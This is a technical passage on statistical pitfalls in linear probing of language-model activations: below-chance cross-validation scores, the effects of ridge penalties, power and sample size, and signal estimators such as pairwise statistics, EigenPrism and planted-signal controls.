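Correlation also dips near n = d, so changing the score doesn't fully solve the problem. Without a ridge penalty, correlation peaks at 0.11 near 2,200 examples, falls almost to zero at 4,096, and doesn't return to 0.11 until about 5,100. The dip occurs because noise in the weights changes their direction as well as their length, and rescaling the outputs can't correct the direction. A tuned ridge penalty removes the dip.

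Too large a penalty is mostly an error of scale in this example. With 1,000 examples and λ = 2,000, over a hundred times the best value, R² is almost exactly 0, but the correlation on new data is still about 0.10. (With unequal variances, a large penalty also turns the weights towards the high-variance directions, so the correlation can fall too.)

Squaring the correlation gives R² for a least-squares fit on its own training data, but *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) shows that this relation fails for held-out predictions. If a study reports only one of the two scores for held-out data, readers can't calculate the other from it.

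### Why leave-one-out predictions can all be wrong

Suppose a dataset has 50 true and 50 false statements, and a classifier ignores the activations and always predicts the more common label in its training set. In leave-one-out cross-validation, holding out a true statement leaves 49 true and 50 false ones for training, so the classifier predicts "false". For the same reason, it predicts "true" for each false statement. Its accuracy is therefore 0%, although it would score 50% on new data. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) credits this example to Kohavi (1995).

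The same thing happens in regression. Shift the target so that its mean over all n examples is zero. The other n − 1 targets then sum to −yᵢ, so their mean is −yᵢ/(n − 1). A probe that predicts this mean has an error of

yᵢ + yᵢ/(n − 1) = yᵢ × n/(n − 1).

Every squared error is (n/(n − 1))² times the squared target, which gives

R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))².

Under leave-one-out cross-validation, a probe that always predicts the mean of its training set gets an R² of −0.23 with 10 examples, −0.02 with 100 and −0.002 with 1,000. *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (Žliobaitė and Tatti, 2016) derives the formula for this score and proposes comparing the probe with the mean of each training set instead of the mean of the whole dataset. With this correction, predicting the training mean scores exactly 0.

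The effect on R² is small, but the predictions −yᵢ/(n − 1) have a correlation of exactly −1 with the targets at any sample size. For a yes-or-no label, the AUROC is 0.

The leave-one-out formula from the discussion of generalized cross-validation explains when this happens more generally. It gives the held-out prediction as

(ŷᵢ − Sᵢᵢyᵢ)/(1 − Sᵢᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the full-data prediction and Sᵢᵢ is the influence of example i's label on it. When labels are random, ŷᵢ usually follows yᵢ a little, because the probe has trained on it. Subtracting Sᵢᵢyᵢ removes this effect, and nothing is left on average. But if the dataset is so well balanced that the full fit predicts exactly zero everywhere, the subtraction leaves −Sᵢᵢyᵢ/(1 − Sᵢᵢ), which always has the wrong sign.

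The product ab, which no linear probe can read, shows this. With one example of each combination of a = ±1 and b = ±1, a linear fit to all four examples predicts zero for each. The fit has an intercept and two weights, so each Sᵢᵢ is 3/4. Every leave-one-out prediction is therefore −3 times the true label, and the accuracy is 0% instead of the 50% one might expect.

Researchers call this behaviour "anti-learning". *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) demonstrates it on datasets built from exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A neural network's accuracy was above 90% with few folds but fell well below 50% with more, even though more folds leave more data for training.

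### Strong penalties make the bias worse

Biologists encountered this problem in microarray studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, simulated random data and found AUROCs below 0.3 with ten-fold cross-validation. When a fold contains more positives than average, the training set for that fold contains fewer, so the classifier gives every sample in the fold a lower score. Pooling the scores from all folds then ranks many positives below negatives from other folds.

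Computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids this bias, because the shift is the same for every example in a fold. Leave-one-out doesn't allow this, since each fold has only one example. Stratifying the folds so that each has nearly the same class proportions removes most of the bias, but not always all of it. With 30 examples in ten folds, each fold has three, which can't be half positive and half negative. Parker and colleagues found that even this mismatch could cause a substantial bias. They correct it by dropping a few random training examples so that every training set has the same class proportions.

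*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured how the penalty affects the bias by fitting logistic regressions to random features and labels, with at least 250 examples per dataset. The average leave-one-out AUROC was 0.23. It was 0.48 with the weakest penalty and exactly 0 with the strongest ones, because a heavily penalised classifier predicts little more than the average training label.

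This could mislead someone who chooses the penalty by pooled AUROC. On data about side effects of cancer immunotherapy, the penalties that scored best under leave-one-out were at least 10,000 times weaker than those that scored best after Austin and colleagues corrected the bias. Their correction also removes a training example whose label is the opposite of the left-out example's. It raised the best AUROC from 0.817 to 0.845.

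A real signal can disappear in the same way. Suppose someone uses leave-one-out on 1,000 data points from the running example and pools the predictions. At the best λ, 16.4, the expected correlation falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. At λ = 2,000 it is about −0.66, although the same probe would have a correlation of 0.10 on new data. At this λ, the probe's outputs vary so little that the tiny shifts in the training mean affect the predictions as much as the activations do. R² is about −0.002, so it is less misleading than correlation here.

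Choosing λ by squared error, as RidgeCV does by default, avoids the problem. The leave-one-out squared error of a constant prediction is on average n/(n − 1) times the target's variance, which is also the prediction's expected error on new data.

For least squares, the bias is small in larger datasets. In Tipton's formulas, the expected covariance between targets and leave-one-out predictions is proportional to n × (population R²) − 1. The −1 is the bias, so it can outweigh the signal only if the population R² is below 1/n.

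### Below-chance decoding in neuroscience

A test can be unfair even when every fold has equal numbers of each class, because other features of the design can be unbalanced. Görgen and colleagues give a brain-imaging example with four runs, each containing condition A and condition B once. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two, a standard precaution called counterbalancing. Suppose the brain responds the same way to A and B, and the measurement is 10 on every first trial and 20 on every second trial.

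Over all four runs, A and B have the same average, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. If we leave out a run in which A came first, A came second in two of the other three, so its average over those three is 16.7, against 13.3 for B. The classifier learns that high values mean A and gets both trials in the held-out run wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%. Holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives an accuracy of exactly 50%.

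Probing datasets have similar designs. For example, a researcher might balance which answer option comes first, or which of two names appears in the prompt, across the whole dataset. Random folds break that balance, and activations usually encode these surface features strongly.

Small samples can produce low scores even without counterbalancing. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, found that cross-validated accuracy can be well below chance when both the sample and the effect are small. If the two classes have equal means in the whole dataset, any difference between their means in the training set must come with an opposite difference in the test set. With three folds, the test difference is −2 times the training difference. Jo Etzel's blog post on the paper (2016) illustrates this with 12 examples per class and a weak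 true difference. In one fold, the classifier got seven of eight test examples wrong.

This mechanism doesn't lower the average accuracy over many random datasets. If the examples are independent and every fold has equal numbers of each class, accuracy still averages 50% when the labels are unrelated to the activations, so very low scores in some datasets offset high scores in others. Etzel interprets below-chance results as a sign of low statistical power, and accuracies below about 45% as a sign that something may also be wrong with the analysis.

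### The probes that scored below 50%

A similar puzzle came up for language models in a 2024 online discussion among AI safety researchers. One of them had found that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could recover the XOR of two unrelated features, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". To check whether this depended on what the model had learned, the researcher shuffled the values within its weights and trained new probes. Some of the new probes had accuracies well below 50%.

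The data were 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated versions. The training set was a random 80% of each, or 2,400 statements in total, and the activations had 5,120 dimensions. Another participant objected that if there were no signal, a probe trained on enough independent data should do no worse than always predicting the more common label.

The discussion traced the low scores to the split. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set contains more of the true ones, the probe may learn that "India" means "true" and then do badly on the test set, which contains more of the false ones. If two of the ten statements are held out at random, a probe that relied entirely on this cue would be right only about 28% of the time, counting it as half right when the training statements are evenly split. Negation could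 make the effect stronger, because each statement has a nearly identical counterpart with the opposite truth value. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, recognising the city leads to the wrong answer. Parker and colleagues had anticipated this type of bias, warning that unidentified subgroups within a class might be unevenly divided between folds.

One participant proposed drawing both the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset. This makes the draws independent, but some statements appear in both sets. With 500 training draws from 1,500 statements, more than a quarter of the test draws would also be in the training set, so a probe that memorises statements would score too high.

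The original researcher instead reran the probes on 10,000 inputs, each made of randomly generated text followed by words such as "true" or "banana". None of the accuracies was far below 50%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the rerun changed both the amount of data and its content. A more direct test would keep the original statements and put all those about the same city and country on the same side of the split.

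The shuffled model probably had no linear truth signal, so the low accuracy wasn't a false negative. But the same split could cancel a weak signal in an intact model and produce an accuracy near 50%, which would attract much less attention than one far below 50%.

### Finding the cause of a below-chance score

If R² is negative but the correlation is positive, the researcher can fit a slope and an intercept to the probe's outputs on separate labelled data, then score the rescaled outputs on a third set. In the running example with 20,000 examples, the slope would be about 0.49, and R² would rise from −0.006 to about 0.10, nearly the same as for a tuned ridge probe. At 4,500 examples, R² would rise only to 0.005, because most of the remaining problem is the direction of the weights, which rescaling doesn't change. The rescaling data must be separate from the probe's training data. When Austin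 and colleagues standardised predictions against the classifier's own training predictions, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached AUROCs above 0.8 on random data with very unequal classes.

Sampling error alone can explain a correlation slightly below 0, or an AUROC or accuracy slightly below 50%. For example, accuracy on 600 independent test statements has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the score is further below chance, the researcher should look for mislabelled data and for links between the training and test sets. It isn't safe to reverse the predictions and report the result as a signal. Austin and colleagues built a predictor that ignores the activations and outputs minus the average training label, and its leave-one-out AUROC is 1 on any dataset.

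Grouped splits keep examples with shared content on the same side of the split. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a study of whether language models match names written in different scripts, kept each fact within a single fold. Some overlap can remain after grouping. In the study's separate fixed split, 76 of the 120 test entities had a non-matching name that came from the training set. Accuracy on non-matching pairs was at least 99% with or without this overlap, so the overlap had little effect on those pairs.

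Shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis with the same folds shows what score the procedure gives when there is no signal. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) did this for a text classifier, using folds that kept all the text from each prompt in the same fold and balanced the labels. The average AUROC over 20 shuffles was 0.515, so that split had no obvious bias toward below-chance scores.

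An ordinary shuffle keeps the total number of true and false labels, so it can reveal bias from unequal classes across folds, but it breaks the balance within each city or country. In the India example, accuracy would be about 50% with shuffled labels, even though it is 28% with the real ones. A commenter on Etzel's post described this pattern, with about 30% accuracy on the real labels and 50% on shuffled ones, and Etzel advised checking for mislabelling and for balance across folds. Shuffling labels only within each group can reproduce a bias from balanced groups, because India would still have five true and five false statements.

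To identify which part of the design is responsible, Görgen and colleagues run the same analysis with a design variable in place of the brain data. In their example, the trial number alone gives 0% accuracy. For the city statements, a researcher could replace each activation with a code for the city's country. If the probe still scores below 50%, the split is biased regardless of what the model represents.

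## How much data a negative result needs, and tests that need less

A score near chance is evidence against a signal only if the signal would probably have produced a higher score. A test's power is the probability that it detects a signal when one exists. Power depends on the size of the signal and on the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test gives a positive result when there is no signal, usually set at 5%. At that rate, a negative result from a test with 80% power is almost five times as likely without the signal as with it. With 20% power the ratio is only 1.2, so a negative result is very weak evidence against a signal.

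### A detection threshold for probes

Hai and Li work out the power of a bias probe under a simple model. A fraction α of texts contain a marker of the property, such as a gendered word, and the other texts carry no information about the label. The marked texts form two Gaussian clusters, one per class. The separation s is the distance between the cluster means along the best direction, in within-class standard deviations. With n held-out texts, half from each class, the smallest fraction that the test can reliably detect is about

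α\*(n) ≈ 2.05 (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n).

Here δ is the false-alarm rate and γ is the miss rate, not the aspect ratio. z_q is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. A false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% (80% power) give z values of 1.64 and 0.84.

Without a signal, the AUROC on n held-out texts averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). With a weak signal, the best linear probe has an AUROC about 0.28αs above 0.5. The formula's threshold is the α at which this excess equals 2.49 standard deviations.

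If s is 1 and there are 100 test texts, α\* is 0.51. An auditor could therefore easily miss the signal unless about half of the texts contained a marker. With 10,000 test texts, a marker in 5% of them would be enough.

The formula is too optimistic for large separations. When s is above about 6, the probe already ranks nearly all marked texts correctly, so moving the clusters further apart can't improve the AUROC. For s = 10 and 300 test texts, the formula gives a threshold of 0.03, but the exact model gives 0.09.

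Language models can have separations this large. Hai and Li tested BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2 on gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a marker, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute, with estimated separations between 8 and 40. When only 30% of 300 sentences contained one, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The best possible value was about 0.755, so most of the drop came from the unmarked sentences. In each combination, the separation measured on fully marked sentences predicted the AUROC at nine values of α, with a median error of 0.015.

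Those sentences came from templates. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase them, the separations roughly halved. In Qwen, s for gender fell from 8.3 to 2.8. A power calculation based on templates may therefore overstate the chance of detecting the same property in natural text.

### The cost of learning the direction

Hai and Li's threshold assumes that the probe already has the best weights. Here n counts only the examples used to test those weights, not the examples needed to learn them. The number of dimensions, d, doesn't appear in the formula.

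The yes-or-no version of the running example shows how much this leaves out. Its classes have a separation of 1, and every example contains the signal. The table gives the number of labelled examples needed for 80% power. The trained probes use half of these for training and half for testing.

| Test | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Best direction, known in advance | 30 |
| Mean-difference probe | 1,330 |
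| LDA with the pseudo-inverse | 2,850 |

More data can also reduce the power of LDA. With 8,192 examples, each half has as many examples as there are dimensions, and power falls almost to the false-alarm rate.

Hai and Li's own simulations needed less extra data. They detected the signal half the time when the fraction of marked texts was 2 to 2.5 times the predicted threshold. Because the threshold falls as 1/√n, that gap corresponds to needing four to six times as many examples. Hai and Li attribute it to training.

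They also prove a separate lower bound on that quantity. The bound depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. They estimated it at between 4 and 7 for the six models. But these estimates describe a possibly curved surface, which can extend along many more linear directions, so they don't show that a linear probe has only a few weights to learn.

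A more flexible probe tends to need even more data. Hai and Li tested probes in 72 settings with 300 examples each. A linear probe detected the signal in 69 settings, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel classifier in 46. Switching to a nonlinear probe after a null result can therefore make a false negative more likely.

### How many labels real probes needed

Wu and Wei measured learning curves on real activations. They built their own datasets because many public ones were too easy. On 7 of 14 public safety datasets, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels. In the new datasets, each example is paired with one that has the opposite label and differs only in the words that determine the label.

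On the task of judging whether statements are true, all seven Qwen2.5 models scored near chance when the all-layer probe had few labels. Wu and Wei define error as 1 − AUROC and fit the curve

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀/(n + D₀).

The floor is the error with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway there from chance, about 8,200 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The fitted curves imply these AUROCs:

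| Labels | 0.5B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

With a million labels, both models score far above chance. Someone who compared them at 1,000 labels might conclude that only the large one represents truth. A comparison at one small sample size reflects how quickly each probe learns as well as how much information the activations contain.

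The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of labels grows. The all-layer probe needed about 3,700 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.85 on the 14-billion-parameter model and 6,800 on the 32-billion-parameter one. To reach 0.90, it needed 17,000 labels on the smaller model and 9,900 on the larger. The smaller model therefore looks better at 5,000 labels and the larger one at 10,000. D₀ also doesn't fall steadily with model size. It was 975 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2,132 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

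The number of labels a probe needs depends on the property. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe needed about 600 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 at recognising harmful requests, but 310,000 to reach it for truth.

The choice of probe also matters. A linear probe that read one layer at the last token had a D₀ of 1,788 on the smallest model and only 15 on the largest. On the largest model, it has 8,192 weights, compared with 655,360 for the all-layer probe, and its AUROC with 32 labels was 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe did better once it had tens of thousands of labels, so its poor scores at small n came from having too few labels to train it well.

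In describing their fits, Wu and Wei mention no curve on which more labels made a probe worse. This agrees with the theory for tuned penalties, because they chose the last-token probe's penalty from eight values in every run. But they could have missed a peak in error. Each label count was about three times the previous one, so a narrow peak could fall between two counts, and the formula they fitted can't represent a rise in error.

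### Why detecting a signal takes less data than learning it

A researcher can test whether a linear signal exists without finding its direction. In the running example, the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples is an unbiased estimate of the best weights, which have a squared length of 0.20. With 1,000 examples, the estimate has a squared length of about 4.3, because noise in 4,096 coordinates adds about 4.1. Its direction is therefore mostly wrong, and even a tuned ridge probe has an expected R² of only 0.009. But the total amount of noise is predictable, so the researcher can subtract it from the estimate's squared length.

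The subtraction is simple. Expanding the squared length gives a sum of yᵢyⱼxᵢ·xⱼ over all i and j. The noise adds up in the terms where i equals j, while in the other terms it comes from two independent examples and averages to zero. Leaving out the terms with i = j gives the pairwise statistic

T = Σ yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (n(n − 1)), where the sum runs over all i ≠ j.

This is the same sum whose sign largely determines whether generalized cross-validation selects the largest penalty in a wide grid.

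For centred data with features of variance 1, T is an unbiased estimate of the signal variance, which equals the population R² if the target also has variance 1. Without a signal, the standard deviation of T is about √(2d)/n, which is 0.09 in the running example with 1,000 examples. With the signal, the expected value of T is 0.20, or 2.2 standard deviations above zero. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the signal about 70% of the time with 1,000 examples and 80% of the time with 1,150. An unpenalised probe needs 20,480 examples just to match a constant guess.

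For a signal of fixed strength, the number of examples needed to detect it grows as √d, while the number needed to learn its direction grows as d. Both numbers are larger for weaker signals. With a population R² of 0.05, the pairwise test needs about 4,600 examples for 80% power.

A mean-difference probe with a separate test set benefits from the same effect, because computing its test score amounts to comparing each test example with every training example. But it uses only pairs made of one training example and one test example. In the yes-or-no example, using every pair lowers the number of examples needed from 1,330 to about 920.

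Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, proved that the error of this estimate is at most of order √(d + n)/n when the features have mean zero and a known covariance matrix. The features can be non-Gaussian as long as their fourth moments are bounded. The result doesn't require the target to be a linear function plus independent noise, so it also covers labels that the text fully determines. They also cite a lower bound showing that no method can do fundamentally better. With fewer than some constant times √d examples, no test can reliably distinguish pure noise from a signal that explains 99% of the target.

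Hai and Li use a similar idea to estimate s. They split the data in half so that the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, compute the difference between the class means on each half, and multiply the results. With 300 examples in 768 dimensions and a true separation of zero, the usual formula gave 3.24 and their version gave 0.50.

### When the variances are unequal

The pairwise statistic has the same weakness as ridge when variance differs across directions. It multiplies each direction's contribution to the signal by the variance along that direction, and high-variance directions also add most of the noise. In the earlier example, 96 directions have variance 100 and 4,000 have variance 1. The table compares that example with the running example, again for a population R² of 0.20.

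| Location of the signal | Expected T | Standard deviation without a signal, n = 1,000 | Examples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1,150 |
| 96 high-variance directions | 20 | 1.4 | 200 |
| 4,000 low-variance directions | 0.20 | 1.4 | 17,300 |

Uneven variances make a signal easier to detect if it lies along high-variance directions and much harder to detect if it lies along low-variance ones. With 1,000 examples, the test detects the low-variance signal about 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

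If the covariance matrix is known, whitening the activations restores the result for equal variances, wherever the signal lies. Kong and Valiant's guarantee requires every variance to be close to 1 after whitening. In 4,096 dimensions, estimating the covariance matrix well enough to keep them all within 10% of 1 would need about 1.7 million unlabelled activations. The average effect on T is much smaller than this worst case suggests. For Gaussian activations, estimating the covariance matrix from 100,000 separate examples inflates the expected value of T by about 4%.

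Kong and Valiant also developed a method for unknown covariance. They can't estimate the signal variance, w\*ᵀΣw\*, directly without bias, but pairs of examples give an unbiased estimate of w\*ᵀΣ²w\*, chains of three give w\*ᵀΣ³w\*, and so on. They weight these estimates so that their sum is close to w\*ᵀΣw\*. In simulations with variances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate was clearly biased when it used only pairs. Adding chains of three made the bias negligible compared with the random error.

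In theory, the method needs slightly fewer than d examples. If the largest variance and the length of w\* are bounded, estimating the signal to within a small error ε takes a number of examples proportional to d^(1−√ε), which is d^0.8 for an error of 0.04. If no variance is close to zero, somewhat fewer suffice. Kong and Valiant proved that both rates are the best possible, and that without bounds on the covariance and the weights, any method needs a number of examples at least proportional to d to tell a perfect linear signal from pure noise.

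The guarantee is weakest for signals in low-variance directions. In the earlier example with two equally predictive signals, the target that depends on a direction of variance 0.01 has a weight of 4.5, and the largest variance is 10. To guarantee an error below 0.1, we would need chains of about 63 examples, and the random error in the bound grows extremely fast with chain length.

Kong and Valiant's test on text avoided this difficulty. They estimated how well word vectors from tasting notes could predict the scores of 150,000 wines. Before applying their method, they used the whole dataset, without the scores, to make the variances more equal, and removed the 5% or 10% of directions with the least variance. This left 1,950 dimensions in one version and 9,000 in the other. The estimates were about as accurate as in the simulations. On activations, the same preparation would discard any signal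 in the removed directions.

### Estimating the signal from a failed fit

When examples outnumber dimensions, the researcher can estimate the noise variance without knowing the covariance matrix. Dividing an unpenalised probe's training error by 1 − γ, where γ is again d/n, gives an unbiased estimate. In the running example with 8,192 examples, a training error of about 0.40 gives a noise variance of 0.80, which implies a population R² of 0.20.

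The standard error of this estimate is about 0.015, even though the probe has an expected held-out R² of −0.60. With 4,500 examples the standard error is about 0.055, which is still small enough to detect the signal. Statistics packages report almost the same estimate under the name adjusted R².

Because least squares is unaffected by rescaling, the estimate works equally well for signals in high-variance and low-variance directions. But it requires independent examples. On the wine data, Kong and Valiant found that the underlying noise estimate was significantly biased when n was close to d, probably because wines with similar tasting notes also had similar scores.

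### Related estimators in statistics and genetics

Kong and Valiant extended work by the statistician Lee Dicker. His 2014 estimator also has an error of order √d/n, but he proved this for independent Gaussian features of equal variance and a linear target with Gaussian noise.

Janson, Barber and Candès (2015), in *EigenPrism*, developed a method that also gives a confidence interval. It applies when dimensions outnumber examples and starts from the same assumptions as Dicker's. The researcher projects the labels onto the eigenvectors of XXᵀ/d. If an eigenvalue is q, the expected squared projection is

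q × signal variance + noise variance.

Plotting the squared projections against q would therefore give a straight line on average, with the signal variance as its slope. EigenPrism estimates this slope with a weighted sum of the squared projections. The weights add up to zero, which cancels the noise variance, and EigenPrism uses a numerical optimiser to find the weights that make the interval as short as possible.

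In the running example with 1,000 examples, the 95% interval would extend at least 0.18 on either side of the estimate. A researcher might then report that the population R² is probably below 0.4, which is much more informative than saying the probe failed. With far fewer examples than dimensions, the eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the slope becomes hard to estimate.

EigenPrism also assumes the signal has no preferred direction relative to the principal directions of the training data. If the signal lies in high-variance directions, the line is too steep and the estimate is too high. If it lies in low-variance directions, the estimate is too low and the interval could exclude the true value. Janson and colleagues found that coverage held up in simulations with strongly non-Gaussian features and in some cases with correlated ones, but it might not hold for activations with massive coordinates.

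Geneticists have long faced the same problem when estimating how much of the variation in a trait, such as height, comes from genes, because they usually have far more genetic variants than people. Haseman–Elston regression estimates that share from whether people with similar genomes also have similar traits. According to Kong and Valiant, it is essentially the pairwise statistic on a different scale. Another widely used method, GREML, treats the effects of the variants as random draws from one normal distribution and estimates their variance by maximum likelihood. For a probe, that would mean assuming every feature is equally likely to contribute to the signal.

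Genetics also has a puzzle that resembles a spurious null, known as "missing heritability". Predictions of traits from measured variants explained much less variation than twin studies had suggested. Janson and colleagues note that one proposed explanation is that the effects are weak and spread over many rare variants.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test gives the false-alarm threshold without requiring Gaussian activations or a known covariance. It shuffles the labels many times, computes the statistic for each shuffle and compares the real value with the results. If the labels are unrelated to the activations and the examples are independent, every ordering of the labels is equally likely, so the real value has only a 5% chance of being among the top 5%. Recomputing the pairwise statistic takes little compute because XXᵀ stays the same for every shuffle.

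The researcher must repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of penalty and layer. Using a standard formula instead can produce too many false alarms. The formula gives the exact mean and variance of the AUROC when labels are shuffled on a separate test set. Hai and Li applied it to pooled cross-validation scores from random features, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was between 7% and 11%, because probes from different folds share training labels. It rose to between 22% and 37% when they also treated five random splits of the same data as independent.

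Hai and Li corrected for this by multiplying the assumed standard deviation by 1.4. The false-alarm rate fell to between 2% and 4%, except when the data contained duplicated sentences. The correction also reduces power, so detecting the same signal takes about twice as many examples. Rerunning the whole cross-validation on shuffled labels would set a threshold specific to the dataset and avoid an unnecessarily large margin.

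Repeated prompts cause a more serious problem for the pairwise statistic. Suppose 1,000 rows contain four copies of each of 250 prompts, with the same label on every copy. Each pair of copies adds about 4,096 to the sum, and together these pairs raise T by about 12 even with no signal. The researcher should leave out pairs from the same prompt and shuffle labels between whole groups of copies. The test then has only the power of 250 examples.

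A permutation test gives the correct false-alarm rate when variances are uneven, but it doesn't make a signal that is poorly aligned with the high-variance directions easier to detect. If the covariance matrix is well estimated, the researcher can test both the raw and the whitened activations, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for each. In the example with 96 high-variance directions and 1,000 labels, the raw test would almost always detect a signal in those directions. The whitened test would detect a signal in the other 4,000 directions about 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the raw test alone.

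## Telling a failed estimator from an absent signal

When a probe scores at chance, a researcher can try a different estimator on the same activations and labels. If the score clearly rises on new data, the first estimator missed a signal. If the score stays at chance, the researcher still needs to know how large a signal the probe could have detected. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort and end with planting an artificial signal, which measures this directly.

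### Sizes, spectrum and degrees of freedom

A null result is hard to interpret without n, d, λ, the spectrum and the effective degrees of freedom. Here n should count independent texts or prompts, not rows. If the degrees of freedom are close to n, the probe can fit most of the noise in its labels. If they are close to zero, the penalty has shrunk the probe's fit almost to nothing, including any signal.

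In the running example, an unpenalised probe fits 4,096 directions with only 4,500 examples, so its R² of −7.9 isn't evidence against a signal.

### The score at different sample sizes

The next check is to refit the probe on subsets of the training data and plot the score against n, on both sides of n = d if there are enough labels. The test set should stay the same.

For an unpenalised probe, a sharp drop near n = d shows that the estimator is failing, not that a signal exists, because random labels cause the same drop. With 4,500 examples, the expected R² is −7.9 with the running example's signal and about −10 with no signal. The curve is more informative if the researcher tunes λ at each sample size. If the score is still rising at the largest n, more data would raise it further. A flat curve at zero means either that there is no linear signal or that every sample was too small to detect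 one.

Comparisons between properties need equal sample sizes too. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a linear map turns a model's representation of a subject, such as a company, into that of a related object, such as its CEO. They fitted each map by ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 1, and every relation had fewer training pairs than dimensions. A relation with 40 pairs could therefore look less linear than an equally linear one with 400. Unpenalised maps gave similar results, but they were fitted to the same limited data. Refitting every relation on the same number of pairs would be a better check.

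### The score at different penalties

The researcher should also plot the score against λ, on a grid wide enough that the best value isn't at either end. There are three main outcomes:

- **The score peaks above zero inside the grid.** If the peak holds up on new data, there is a signal, and the original penalty hid it.
- **The score rises towards zero as λ grows and never exceeds it.** The data show no signal in the high-variance directions, but one could still lie in the low-variance directions.
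- **The best λ is the smallest in the grid.** The signal may be strong, or it may lie in low-variance directions. The researcher should extend the grid downwards and try whitening.

### Three estimators on the same split

Comparing the mean difference, ridge and shrinkage LDA by AUROC shows whether the covariance estimate matters. If the mean difference works and a lightly penalised ridge probe doesn't, the penalty is probably too weak. The opposite result suggests that correlated noise obscures the signal along the mean-difference direction, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

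If all three probes fail, that is weaker evidence of an absent signal than three independent failures would be, because the probes are closely related. With few labels, all three are poor at detecting low-variance signals.

### Shuffled labels

The researcher should rerun the whole pipeline on shuffled labels, using the same split. If the shuffled scores centre well away from 0.5, the split is biased. If they centre on 0.5 and the real score lies among them, the pipeline hasn't detected a signal.

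The real score should be compared with a percentile of the shuffled scores, not with their maximum. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that the maximum grows with the number of shuffles, so running more shuffles to estimate chance more carefully would make the test harder to pass. The study refitted two models' probes on shuffled labels 200 times each. The real margins were 6.3 and 3.3 times the standard deviation of the shuffled results, and no shuffled refit reached either margin.

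### Why an easy positive control isn't enough

Some researchers test their pipeline on a property it should certainly find. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In five models with up to 3 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.68, below the 0.70 they had required in advance. The same pipeline perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so they describe the failures as "a measured absence".

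A perfect score on an easy property doesn't show that the pipeline could find a weak signal. The study had only 17 to 84 usable questions per model. Four of the five models also beat their shuffled-label thresholds, and Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that a weak signal is present. A better control would be about as strong as the signal the researcher is looking for.

### Planting a signal

A researcher can create such a control by planting a signal of known size in the real activations:

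1. Estimate the principal directions from a large set of unlabelled activations, and choose one.
2. Project each labelled activation onto that direction, and rescale the projections to mean 0 and variance 1. Call the result z.
3. Rescale the real target in the same way and shuffle it, so that it is unrelated to the activations. Call this u.
4. Choose a population R², ρ, and create the target y = √ρ z + √(1 − ρ) u.
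5. Run the complete pipeline on y, including the choice of λ and layer.
6. Repeat with new shuffles, other values of ρ and other directions, and count how often the pipeline detects the signal.

With ρ = 0.20, for example, y = 0.447z + 0.894u. A text with z = 2 and u = −1 gets a target of 0. If the dataset contains paraphrases, the researcher should shuffle whole groups of paraphrases.

For a yes-or-no label, the researcher can shuffle the labels and then move the two classes' activations apart along the chosen direction. A separation of one standard deviation is 10 units along a direction with variance 100 and 1 unit along a direction with variance 1.

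The earlier example with 96 directions of variance 100 and 4,000 of variance 1 shows what the test can reveal. Suppose a ridge probe has 1,000 training texts and uses the λ with the lowest expected squared error. The error law gives these correlations between its outputs and the planted target on new texts:

| Planted population R² | Direction with variance 100 | Direction with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
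| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

With 500 test texts, a correlation must exceed about 0.07 to pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The probe would usually detect a high-variance signal that explains 5% of the target, but it would usually miss a signal in the low-variance direction that explains 50%. The correlation in that direction stays close to zero until the planted R² reaches about 0.62. Below that, fitting the signal would add more error than it removes, so the best λ is large enough to erase it.

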